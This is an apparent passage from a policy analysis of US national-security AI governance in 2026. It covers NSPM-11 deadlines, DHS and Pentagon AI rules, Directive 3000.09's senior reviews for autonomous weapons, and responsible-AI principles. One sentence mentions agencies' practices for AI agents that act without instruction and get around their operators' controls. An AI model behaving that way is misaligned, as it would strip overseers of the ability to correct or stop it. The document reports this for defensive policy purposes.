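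The accountability pillar is also narrower than its name suggests. It makes commanders and agency heads responsible for "these obligations", which in that paragraph concern speech, bias, surveillance and civil liberties. A different paragraph gives the duty to field reliable and controllable systems to the whole national security enterprise. If a model misread a radar picture and people died, the operative text would not identify who was responsible. Responsibility would have to come from ordinary military law and the chain of command, which Trump praised in the memorandum's opening section.

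### Eleven deadlines, and what has come of them

| Due | Task | Who owes it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September 2026 | Update of Directive 3000.09 | Secretary of War |
| | Policy on AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and OMB |
| | Classified annex | Nobody named |
| | Plan for access to advanced computing | The president's science and technology adviser and OMB |
| 3 October 2026 | Faster purchase of models from several vendors | Pentagon, Director of National Intelligence, other agencies with intelligence units |
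| | Partnerships to protect companies' models from theft | Pentagon, Energy Department, Director of National Intelligence, NSA |
| | Shared exchanges of data and models | The same four |
| | First steps towards a reserve of outside AI experts | Office of Personnel Management |
| | AI training curriculum | Pentagon and Director of National Intelligence |
| | Joint strategy for AI risk management, with baseline security practices | Pentagon, Director of National Intelligence, NSA |
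| | Standard TEVV methods | Pentagon, through the NSA, and Director of National Intelligence |

The policy on national security systems matters most because any successor to the 2024 framework would appear there. A week after signing NSPM-11, Trump reorganised the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security rules for these systems. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), a member of the National Security Council staff chairs the committee. Its members are the Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence and the OMB director, who act through their chief information officers, and the NSA director.

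Every agency that owns or operates a national security system must comply with the committee's directives. OMB checks that civilian departments, except for their intelligence units, follow the rules for these systems. But the committee's objectives are about cybersecurity, and its list of advisers has no designated place for a privacy or civil-liberties official. The 2024 framework had required such an official on every agency's AI governance board. NSPM-12 also requires each agency to keep an annual inventory of its national security systems, which would show how many it has but not which of them use AI.

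Web and news searches on 4 December 2026 found no published version of the committee's AI policy. This is only moderate evidence that the policy does not exist, because the newest page found dated from 22 October and the searches did not include the phrase "super intelligence". According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, a recent executive order directs agencies to use that phrase instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. The committee could also have issued its policy without publishing it, because NSPM-11 requires only that it "issue" one, and the committee distributes guidance through a portal for the agencies that run these systems. While writing the policy, the committee also had to review all its existing ones, and NSPM-12 set a deadline of 10 September for that review.

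Those searches did not cover the joint risk strategy, the TEVV methods, the classified annex or the revised Directive 3000.09, so whether they have appeared remains an open question. Finding no public copies would prove little, because the strategy and the methods go to White House officials for review "prior to publication". The October deadline is for submitting the methods, not releasing them, and officials need to publish them only "where appropriate".

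In the meantime, departments' own rules govern much of the military and intelligence use of AI. Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" without specifying which guidance he meant. He also ordered agencies to update their existing policies once the new guidance came out, which implies that those policies remain in force until then.

The Department of Homeland Security has already revised its own policy, Directive 139-08. The new version took effect in September 2026 and covers AI in national security systems and in the department's intelligence units. As MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reported, the Chief AI Officer may now waive any requirement in the directive, "including prohibited uses of AI at DHS". The officer must consult relevant officials, document the reasons, and stay within law, regulation and government-wide policy.

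That last condition would have been a stronger limit before June. The 2024 prohibitions were government-wide policy, so a departmental officer could not have waived them. The main government-wide bans on AI in the department's national security systems are now the three in NSPM-11.

If an intelligence office at the department wants a model to suggest names for a terrorist watchlist, and that use is high-impact under the definition borrowed from M-25-21, the directive requires human oversight. It also still forbids staff to rely solely on AI output for an arrest or search. The Chief AI Officer could waive either rule. Waivers under the 2024 framework expired after a year unless renewed. In FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology noted that the new waivers have no expiry date and need no independent review by the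 privacy or civil-rights offices. "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule," he said. His objection seems right about the design, though neither news report mentions the officer granting a waiver.

The Pentagon has also issued new rules on AI-written software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction in force since 8 September. Developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified, a human must approve changes to functions critical to security or safety, and each project must keep a record of the models it used. These requirements are close to the kind of concrete practice that NSPM-11 lacks, but they cover only software development.

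The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA have meanwhile published ten voluntary practices for frontier developers on handling AI agents that act without instruction and get around their operators' controls. ExecutiveGov links these practices to the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, and neither of the two departmental documents has a reported link to NSPM-11. The administration is still writing rules, but it is hard to attribute any of these to NSPM-11.

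### How much has changed?

Experts disagreed about NSPM-11 within days of its signing. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, from the think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, contains separate assessments by Nguyen and Horowitz.

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on emerging military technology, saw "more continuity than change" beneath the rhetoric. He thought the emphasis on a human chain of command matched both the Biden memorandum and what experts from both parties had long argued. The texts offer considerable support for his view. Both presidents wanted rapid access to commercial frontier models, a choice of suppliers, AI that agencies could share, and yearly reviews of agency guidance. They also wanted national security rules as close as practicable to OMB's civilian ones.

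However, the two memoranda are mostly alike in the half of the policy that promotes AI. NSPM-11 does not mention human rights or international law, both of which recur throughout NSM-25. It also omits Chief AI Officers, governance boards and whistleblower protections. The State Department's task has changed from promoting international norms to working with allies against threats from foreign AI. Horowitz made his judgement conditional on the administration taking its accountability language seriously, and he doubted that people would trust it to do so.

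Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, rejected the labels "deregulation" and "acceleration" for Trump's approach. In his view, the government cannot build frontier models itself, so it is developing ways to trust models that others build. He said Biden sent frontier testing through NIST on a voluntary basis, whereas Trump "brings testing in-house and makes assurance a term of the contract".

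The contrast is overstated. NIST's voluntary tests under Biden covered dangers to the public, and models for national security use were already evaluated in-house. The new elements are a common set of methods, a planned test range, and the absence of the Commerce Department, which houses NIST, from the memorandum's addressees. The contract clauses mentioned in the assurance pillar concern vendors' power to disable or alter a system, and do not expressly cover reliability or the other three properties. Nguyen also described the new testing as including "independent evaluation", but NSPM-11 does not require it. The 2024 framework did, at least "to the extent practicable".

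The shift towards security agencies is easier to see in an executive order that Trump signed three days earlier. According to Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), the NSA decides which systems count as "covered frontier models", and developers can submit those models to the government for review before release, though this testing is still voluntary.

Klare, writing for the Arms Control Association, read the order and the memorandum together as a turn towards caution. He contrasted the testing requirement and the ban on unlawful surveillance with Trump's 2025 directives, which had told officials to undo Biden's measures and dismantle regulatory barriers. He is right that the new policy is more cautious than those directives. But until 5 June, agencies' formal obligations came from NSM-25 and its framework, which set considerably stricter requirements for high-impact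 AI, so the new testing requirement loosened the formal rules.

The most critical reading came from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC accused the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties while giving agencies little guidance on how to protect them. It also objected that the memorandum refers to the privacy of "American citizens", since constitutional and privacy protections cover many noncitizens too. The legal effect of that wording is probably small, because a memorandum cannot narrow constitutional rights and the surveillance ban is not limited to citizens. As an instruction to officials, however, it is a step back from the 2024 framework, which used the broader category of "U.S. persons".

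EPIC's main charge, that NSPM-11 provides no framework like the one it repealed, accurately describes the text, but EPIC did not mention that Trump had ordered a governance policy for these systems. If the committee and OMB copied M-25-21 closely, agencies would again have to write impact assessments and test high-impact AI before use. Targeting aids might get stricter treatment than in 2024, because M-25-21 presumes that AI used in attacks that could cause significant injury is high-impact, while the 2024 framework left that judgement to the agency. The nine prohibitions would still be gone, since M-25-21 has no list of banned uses. Trump asked for consistency with M-25-21 only "to the extent appropriate", so the committee could lawfully adopt much less of it.

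## What must happen before the Pentagon builds or fields an autonomous weapon?

Three senior Pentagon officials must approve most autonomous weapons before full development begins, and three must approve them again before troops use them. The rule comes from Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter, then the deputy defence secretary, first issued in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), took effect on 25 January of that year. President Trump ordered an update by 3 September 2026, but news and web searches up to 4 December found no new version, so the 2023 rules appear to still be in force.

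The directive covers lethal and non-lethal weapons, from design and purchase through testing and use. It binds only the Pentagon and the armed forces, so it would not cover an armed drone that the CIA flew.

### Who selects the target

The Pentagon classifies weapons mainly by who selects the target.

Once activated, a **semi-autonomous** weapon is supposed to attack only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that its operator has chosen. It may do other things by itself, such as finding and tracking possible targets, pointing them out to the operator, timing the shot and steering itself to impact. One example is the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, which is a drone that circles over an area and then dives into its target. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), earlier versions could keep chasing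 a target that the operator had picked even after losing the data link.

The Pentagon defines an **autonomous** weapon as one that can select and attack targets after activation "without further intervention by an operator". Just Security notes that the Israeli Harpy drone, which has been able to detect and destroy enemy radar transmitters since the early 1990s, arguably meets this definition.

An **operator-supervised** weapon is an autonomous weapon that can fire without its operator's permission, but the operator can stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable.

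The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon can select a specific target group without picking out every vehicle in it. A particular formation of enemy tanks or flight of aircraft counts as a specific target group, but a type of target, such as every tank of a certain model, does not. A drone sent to destroy six tanks that an operator has seen on a screen is therefore semi-autonomous, while a drone sent to destroy any tank of that model it comes across is autonomous.

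The Pentagon's definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons overlap. It defines autonomous weapons by what they can do and semi-autonomous weapons by what it intends them to do. A drone that can choose its own targets, but that the military means to use only against targets people have chosen, seems to meet both definitions. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. The Altius can carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack.

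Whether such a drone needs the senior reviews seems to depend on how the military intends to use it. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no mode in which the military intends them to act autonomously. A regional commander who later wanted to let the drone choose its own targets would need specific approval, unless the new use was itself exempt. This safeguard is sensible, but it depends on commanders respecting a limit that exists only in policy and perhaps in a software setting.

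### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

The directive's central requirement is that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the weapon's operating environment.

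This standard does not require a human "in the loop" who approves each attack, though people often think it does. The phrase "human in the loop" appears nowhere in the body of the directive. Under the Pentagon's definition, an autonomous weapon is one that needs no human approval for each attack, and the Pentagon has a procedure for approving such weapons.

A commander can exercise judgement before launch by deciding whether to use the weapon, where it may search, for how long and for what. The weapon then has to stay within those limits. The Pentagon requires testing that gives "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. A weapon that cannot do so must stop or get further instructions from an operator. The operator's controls must be easy for a trained person to understand, show the system's status, and include clear procedures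 for switching functions on and off.

The flexible standard makes the most sense for defence. A ship's crew facing dozens of incoming missiles may not have time to approve each interception, and a strict approval rule could get them killed. The case is weaker for a drone that searches for targets over several hours, since there would often be time to get a person's approval. But if the enemy jams the radio link, a drone that needs approval cannot attack.

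The drawback of this flexibility is that the directive sets no minimum level of human judgement. A reviewer who thinks a design leaves too little room for it can cite only the word "appropriate" rather than a specific rule that the design breaks.

Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. In June 2026, NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carried a Bloomberg report on new targeting doctrine that the military had approved in April without publishing it. The doctrine describes a future move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That may well describe current practice accurately, but the directive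 does not require it, so the practice could change without an amendment.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and President Xi Jinping of China had agreed that no major military operation should rest on an AI decision alone. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report from Centrum.cz, notes that the administration has not explained whether a person could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. The directive would allow a person to approve a whole operation, provided that the weapon had passed its reviews.

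### The two senior reviews

The first review comes before "formal development". For the largest programmes, formal development begins at Milestone B, when the Pentagon commits to engineering a product. For others, it begins after the preliminary design review. The second review comes before fielding, which means making the weapon available for operational use.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
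|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgement | The design gives commanders and operators the means to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that the system, its controls, doctrine and training allow it, and allow lawful use |
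| Time and area | The weapon will stay within the commander's limits, or stop, or ask | Not a separate item |
| People and objects that are not targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for the risks to them | Not a separate item |
| Failures | The design addresses and minimises their likelihood and consequences | Safety, anti-tamper and cyber protections are in place, and someone is monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
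| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy countermeasures | Tests have assessed performance in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
| Operators | Not a separate item | Training is adequate, and the controls are easy to understand |
| AI | Plans exist to follow the Pentagon's AI ethics principles and responsible-AI strategy | Use of the AI will be consistent with both |
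| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished a full review |

All three officials have to agree, so any one of them can block a weapon. But they all work under the defence secretary, and nobody from the State Department, Congress or an outside body takes part.

The fielding review does not separately list time and area limits or risks to bystanders. This probably matters less than it seems, because the general testing rules require evidence on the limits and the legal review must address the law of war. Still, the fielding review does not tell reviewers to check that the finished weapon handles bystanders as planned in the design.

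None of the criteria is numerical. Reviewers must be satisfied that testing meets a "sufficient" standard, given what could happen if the weapon hit the wrong target or an intruder took control of it. The Pentagon defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It adds that this does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never firing.

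An Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group supports the reviewers. The under secretary for policy appoints its chair, and its members come from the Joint Staff and the offices responsible for acquisition, research, law, AI and operational testing. Members must be government employees or serving troops. A military service can ask the group whether a weapon needs a senior review and get advice on problems the review might raise.

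The system relies on the services' judgement, because they have to submit their own weapons for review. If a service concludes that a weapon is exempt, Pentagon purchasing rules are supposed to require it to document the reasons, ideally before development and again before fielding. The directive does not require the working group to check that conclusion.

The AI criterion also relies on the Pentagon's responsible-AI work, which is short of staff. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, found that only three of the ten authorised posts in the division that helps teach the responsible-AI guidelines were filled in February, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

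### Exemptions, exclusions and waivers

Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no intended autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend installations with people in them, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people on board, against sudden or overwhelming attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles or vessels;
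- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as a jammer that picks out enemy radars.

The two defensive exemptions cover only weapons that attack equipment. An automatic gun that shoots down drones approaching a base might be exempt if an operator could stop it. The same gun would need both reviews if it selected and fired at enemy soldiers approaching the fence.

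Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's other requirements, including its standard of human judgement, testing rules and legal review. The Pentagon has started to speed up some of these ordinary checks. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that lawyers should review counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the information they need. He also barred services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change created new risk. This is a reasonable response to a fast-growing threat, but many counter-drone weapons probably fall under the defensive exemptions, and those weapons face only the ordinary checks.

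The Pentagon also excludes some things from Directive 3000.09 altogether, including unarmed vehicles, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. The most significant exclusion is for "cyberspace capabilities". The directive would not apply to an AI agent that broke into an enemy's air-defence network, chose which computers to attack and shut them down, all by itself, but a drone that bombed the same air-defence site on its own initiative would need two rounds of approval. The Pentagon does not explain the exclusion in the directive.

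A weapon that needs the senior reviews can still skip them in a case of "urgent military need" if the deputy defence secretary grants a waiver. The vice chairman or any of the three under secretaries may request one. The waiver does not remove the requirements for human judgement, testing and the services' own legal reviews, which are set out elsewhere in the text.

The one-sentence paragraph on waivers does not define urgent military need, require a review of the weapon after the emergency ends, or set an expiry date like the one the 2024 framework set for its waivers. Congress has since added reporting duties for autonomous weapons.

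### A loitering munition that picks its own targets

Suppose the Army wants a munition that can search a 20-by-20-kilometre area for up to an hour and attack the first mobile missile launcher it recognises.

The munition is armed and guided, so the directive covers it. The operator chooses an area and a type of target, "mobile missile launcher," rather than a specific target group, so the weapon is autonomous. No exemption applies, since the Army would use it to attack rather than defend. Adding an abort button would make it operator-supervised, but it would still need the reviews.

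The Army can do a good deal of work before it needs anyone's approval. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official working on the revision, said in 2023 that the reviews do not cover laboratory work, early prototypes or field experiments, according to SOFREP, a military news site. The definitions of formal development and fielding support his account. The Army might already have flown the munition many times on a test range before the first review.

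For that review, the Army would send its request to the office of the under secretary for policy. The Army would have to show that the munition stops searching at the edge of the area and at the end of the hour. It would also have to explain how the munition distinguishes a launcher from a truck, how the design accounts for civilians nearby, and how testers will use decoys and jamming to try to fool it. Lawyers would need to have finished their preliminary legal review.

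Suppose testing then shows that the munition mistakes one civilian lorry in every 500 for a launcher. If it examined 1,000 civilian lorries, it would make about two such mistakes, and each could lead to an attack on a civilian driver. The directive sets no maximum error rate, so the officials at the second review would have to decide whether this was acceptable. They might approve the munition only for areas with little civilian traffic. They would also check that engineers could correct its software quickly and that its operators understood its weaknesses.

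Approval covers only the weapon that the officials reviewed. If the Army later wanted the munition to search for targets in cities, or to attack fuel trucks as well, the change would probably be substantial enough to require both reviews again. The same applies to major changes in the software or in the countermeasures the Army expects from the enemy.

The Army could avoid the senior reviews by redesigning the munition to send video to an operator, who would choose the launcher as its target before it attacks. That would make the munition semi-autonomous. But it would need a working radio link until the operator had chosen, and an enemy with good jammers could make it useless. The extra reviews give programme managers some reason to keep the operator, but probably not a strong one if the weapon cannot do its job that way.

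### Software that only recommends targets

Suppose planners at a combatant command use software that combines drone video, satellite images and intercepted signals to produce a ranked list of 50 possible targets. An officer approves or rejects each one, and aircraft attack the approved targets.

This targeting software would not need a senior review, whether or not it counts as part of a weapon system. If it does not, the directive does not apply to it. If it does, the combined system is semi-autonomous, because a semi-autonomous weapon may point out possible targets to an operator and rank the chosen ones. The directive's rules on testing, training and operator controls would then still apply. The directive takes its definition of "weapon system" from the military's general dictionary and does not discuss targeting software by name, so there is room to argue about which rules apply.

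The directive also treats a hasty approval the same as a careful one. It sets no minimum review time and does not require the officer to have independent evidence. An officer who had to review all 50 targets in an hour would have 72 seconds for each, and would have little basis for rejecting any of them if the screen showed only the software's own summary. The law of war still requires commanders to take precautions, and good units would allow more time.

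If the command connected the software directly to armed drones and removed the officer, the combined system would select and attack targets without further intervention. On the plain meaning of the definition, it would be an autonomous weapon and would need both reviews, even if the drones could only fly to the coordinates they received.

In *Defining Autonomy*, a CSIS paper published after Trump ordered the update, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande address this case. They agree that the Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon by its function, but they say people still apply the definition to the drone or missile and not to the software that commands it. They want the Pentagon to redefine an autonomous weapon as any "agent", whether in a munition or in command software, that can select and engage targets without a human.

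Their proposal seems right for software that gives orders to weapons. It would make explicit what the definition already implies and remove an easy excuse for not submitting a system. But they also suggest covering any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill". That could include software that only recommends targets, or even software that analyses intelligence, and three very senior officials could not review all of it. Limiting the proposal to software that can order an attack would be more practical.

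### What changed in 2023, and what critics wanted

The 2023 revision was modest. Breaking Defense reported that the text grew from 15 pages to 24, adding the Pentagon's AI ethics principles, the working group and a flow chart of the review process. The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* attributes the update to advances in technology, changes in the department and the world, and the department's own schedule for updating directives.

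The 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, referred to a weapon that acts without further intervention by a "human operator". The 2023 version drops "human", but the change is smaller than it looks because the glossary defines an operator as a person. An AI system that supervised a weapon would therefore not count as its operator.

Human Rights Watch (2023) argued that the revision had not radically changed the 2012 policy and was an "inadequate response" to the ethical, legal, accountability and security problems of autonomous weapons. The group objects to more than the quality of the reviews. The directive does not ban any particular weapon, even one that targets people, and better reviews would not satisfy someone who believes that machines should never choose whom to kill. A growing number of governments and campaign groups want international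 rules or a ban.

Horowitz told Breaking Defense in 2022, before the revision came out, that the policy's "fundamental approach" remained sound. His position is easier to defend if the reviews are demanding, which is difficult to judge. On paper, several officials with different jobs must approve a weapon twice, but the criteria have no thresholds, experiments are exempt, and one official can waive the whole process. Breaking Defense reported that advocates and experts thought the flow chart and the working group would help people who build autonomous weapons get through the process. That is a benefit, because a programme manager who does not understand a rule may abandon a useful weapon or ignore the rule, but critics who think approval is too easy would object to this help.

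Figures on how many weapons the officials had approved, rejected or waived would help settle this. The Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

Just Security's criticism is that the definition is unclear. In its example, a brigade launches a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to hide by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the original human choice of target still allows the swarm to look for the individual tanks. A better definition could close this gap, for example by limiting how long after selection and how far from its original position a group remains a valid target.

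The 2023 text expressly rules out general classes of target, so the article is less convincing when it says the Pentagon has not made clear whether "any armored vehicle" could be a specific target group. The text also does not support Just Security's reading that the military currently authorises no offensive, fully autonomous weapon. Just Security found no reports of one in use, but the directive provides a way to get approval and does not record who has used it.

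The definitions now matter outside the Pentagon too, and they came up in the early 2026 dispute over whether the AI company Anthropic could refuse to let the military use its models in fully autonomous weapons. Two parties could sign a contract that mentions "fully autonomous weapons" and mean different things by the term.

### The revision due in September 2026

Trump also told Hegseth in NSPM-11 to review the directive every year after the update, to keep up with AI. CSIS notes that the 2012 and 2023 versions had no yearly review cycle. The update is supposed to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command, according to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026), an online military journal. Trump did not tell the Pentagon to keep, loosen or abolish the two reviews.

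Searches found no revised text to compare with the 2023 version, but they did not include the Pentagon's own list of current directives, so a new version could exist unnoticed. This seems unlikely for a policy that senators, companies and campaigners were all watching, but a three-month delay would not be unusual either.

The Pentagon has meanwhile continued to pursue autonomous weapons. On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. According to the memo, the secretary could "delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress did not pass the necessary legislation. The article does not mention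 Directive 3000.09, which is weak evidence that the revision had not come out by then.

The Army wants to speed up the fielding of "autonomous fires", meaning artillery and similar weapons, by fiscal year 2028, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Under the 2023 rules, the Army would need both senior reviews or a waiver to field any of these weapons that chose their own targets. It would need neither the reviews nor a waiver for a system that moved and loaded itself but fired only at targets soldiers had chosen.

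Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine combat veteran, wrote to Hegseth a week after Trump signed NSPM-11. In his letter, Gallego (2026) warned that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He was also worried that an adversary might deliberately trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, so that the ally would close its bases or airspace to American forces. He put six sets of questions to the Pentagon:

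- How will the new directive prevent friendly fire by autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, or as a result of AI targeting recommendations?
- Has the Pentagon assessed whether adversaries want to use incidents with autonomous weapons to undermine American access to allied territory?
- How is it balancing rapid adoption against the risk that adversaries will manipulate these weapons?
- What safeguards protect civilians in countries that host American forces?
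- Has it briefed allies about autonomous weapons in or passing through their territory, and how often does it do so?
- Who is responsible for preventing and responding to civilian harm from these systems, and does the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon's drone and autonomy office, have staff dedicated to it?

Gallego's first question covers AI targeting recommendations, which do not go through the senior reviews. The last question is also useful because the 2023 working group has no designated member for civilian harm. Gallego wanted answers by 26 June, but searches found no public reply.

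## What do the Pentagon's responsible-AI policies still require?

For AI outside autonomous weapons, the Pentagon's policy starts from five ethical principles that Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted in February 2020. According to *A Closer Look*, an account by the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which then led the department's AI work, the principles apply to both combat and non-combat uses. They therefore cover office software and hospital tools as well as targeting aids that are not subject to the senior reviews in Directive 3000.09.

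### The five principles

Suppose a military hospital buys a model that reads chest X-rays.

- **Responsible.** Staff must use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for the AI they build and use. A doctor who sends a patient home because the model found nothing wrong still answers for that decision.
- **Equitable.** The Pentagon must try to minimise unintended bias. This has had at least one real effect. According to *Ethics for an Automated Army*, guidelines for applying the principles helped a team see that its X-ray system could deny critical care to patients with certain rare conditions. The team then tested it on images of rare conditions.
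- **Traceable.** Staff must understand the technology, and its methods, data sources and documentation must be open to audit. If the model keeps missing collapsed lungs, the hospital should be able to find out what data the developer trained it on.
- **Reliable.** Each system must have explicit, well-defined uses, and the Pentagon must test it for those uses throughout its life. A hospital that had tested the model only on adults would need new tests before using it on children.
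- **Governable.** The Pentagon must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The hospital needs a way to switch the model off and go back to its radiologists.

The last principle, as reproduced in AQMEN's *US Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), requires a means of shutting down a misbehaving system but does not require a person to monitor it. The Washington Times (2020) described the principle more strongly, as a blanket policy that a human monitor can override AI at all times.

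### Turning the principles into practice

In May 2021, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks reaffirmed the principles in a memorandum to senior leaders and combatant commanders on implementing responsible AI (Department of Defense, 2021). Its six tenets covered oversight, users' trust, risk management during purchase and development, checks on what a system is supposed to do, cooperation with allies and industry, and a trained workforce.

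The *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway* followed in June 2022 and divided the work into 64 efforts. In November 2023, the Pentagon released a Responsible AI Toolkit to help project teams assess their systems against the principles. Budget documents on HigherGov, a site that tracks federal contracts, list several pilots and validation exercises of the toolkit for fiscal years 2025 and 2026.

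The Pentagon also issued guidance on generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or code. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that, rather than ban these tools outright, the department urged each of its parts to document the risks of a use, decide which risks it could justify, and plan how to reduce the rest. The guidance did prohibit staff from entering classified or controlled information into public tools.

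Apart from that prohibition, most of these documents were more advisory than binding. Alissa Czyz, who directed a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), told KJZZ that the 2021 document was "a memo" and "not a department instruction", though the department had signalled that staff should implement it. Pentagon directives and instructions are rules that apply until the department changes or cancels them.

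The principles are most clearly binding in the senior reviews of autonomous weapons. For other AI, including targeting aids, a project team could neglect them because no senior official has to check.

The GAO's review, published on 14 October 2026, found some evidence of neglect. It surveyed officials from ten AI projects, and most had taken "at least initial steps" to follow the six tenets. But four said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The survey cannot show how common these problems are, because some of the ten projects were at an early stage and the Pentagon reported 378 AI uses in February, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*.

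Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's responsible-AI strategy were incomplete in April 2026, nearly four years after the strategy came out. The council that coordinates responsible AI across the Pentagon did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. It has since resumed meeting, but it had no charter specifying its duties or how often it must meet.

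### Hegseth's memorandum of January 2026

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy to make the military an "AI-first" force. The Department of War (2026) organised the strategy around seven projects, each with one accountable leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration due within six months. One project develops AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another, GenAI.mil, is meant to give the department's three million staff direct access to leading commercial models at every classification level.

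Hegseth also gave orders that affect every office:

- The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which runs the Pentagon's AI work, must arrange for vendors' newest models to reach users within 30 days of public release.
- An office that refuses the CDAO's request for data must justify the refusal within seven days.
- Each military service and combatant command must name an official to lead AI integration.
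- Military exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI and autonomy will face a review of their funding.

The memorandum treats approvals mainly as obstacles. Hegseth listed testing, certification, contracting, and authorisations to operate (the security sign-offs that let a system run on military networks) among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers". He told staff to treat risk trade-offs "as if we were at war". He also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly under the official in charge of research and engineering and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

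The board's power to grant waivers is very broad because none of the responsible-AI documents is a statute. Hegseth did not require the board to publish its waivers or set an end date for them. President Trump's repeal of the 2024 framework in June loosened the limits on these waivers, as it did for those at Homeland Security. Under Directive 3000.09, only the deputy secretary can waive the directive's senior reviews. Hegseth did not mention the directive, so it is unclear whether he meant the board to have any power over those waivers.

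The most quoted sentence of the memorandum is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth did not define "alignment". AI researchers use the word for how well a system pursues what its designers and users intend, but in an office it can also mean agreement among the people involved. The sentence comes in a passage about adoption rates and cycle times, so he may have meant either. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, cite it as a hint that the Pentagon will favour speed when weighing the risks of delay against others such as tampering. Their inference seems right on both readings, since an official who wants more time for checks would now be going against the secretary's written view.

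Hegseth used the phrase "responsible AI" but gave it a different meaning, and he did not mention the five principles. Under a heading about replacing "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism", he barred models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers and ordered contracts to permit "any lawful use".

### Which documents still stand

Hegseth did not cancel any earlier AI policy by name, but he ordered the CDAO to make all existing AI guidance consistent with his memorandum. The CDAO could therefore rewrite the older documents without another decision from him. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) noted that Hegseth had not explicitly rescinded the department's policy on human control, but warned that commanders might interpret it differently or ignore it.

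| Document | Force | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical principles, February 2020 | Department policy with no penalties; part of the senior reviews for autonomous weapons | Standing; the GAO treats them as current |
| Memorandum on the six tenets, May 2021 | Expected practice, but not an instruction | Standing; the GAO used the tenets in its survey |
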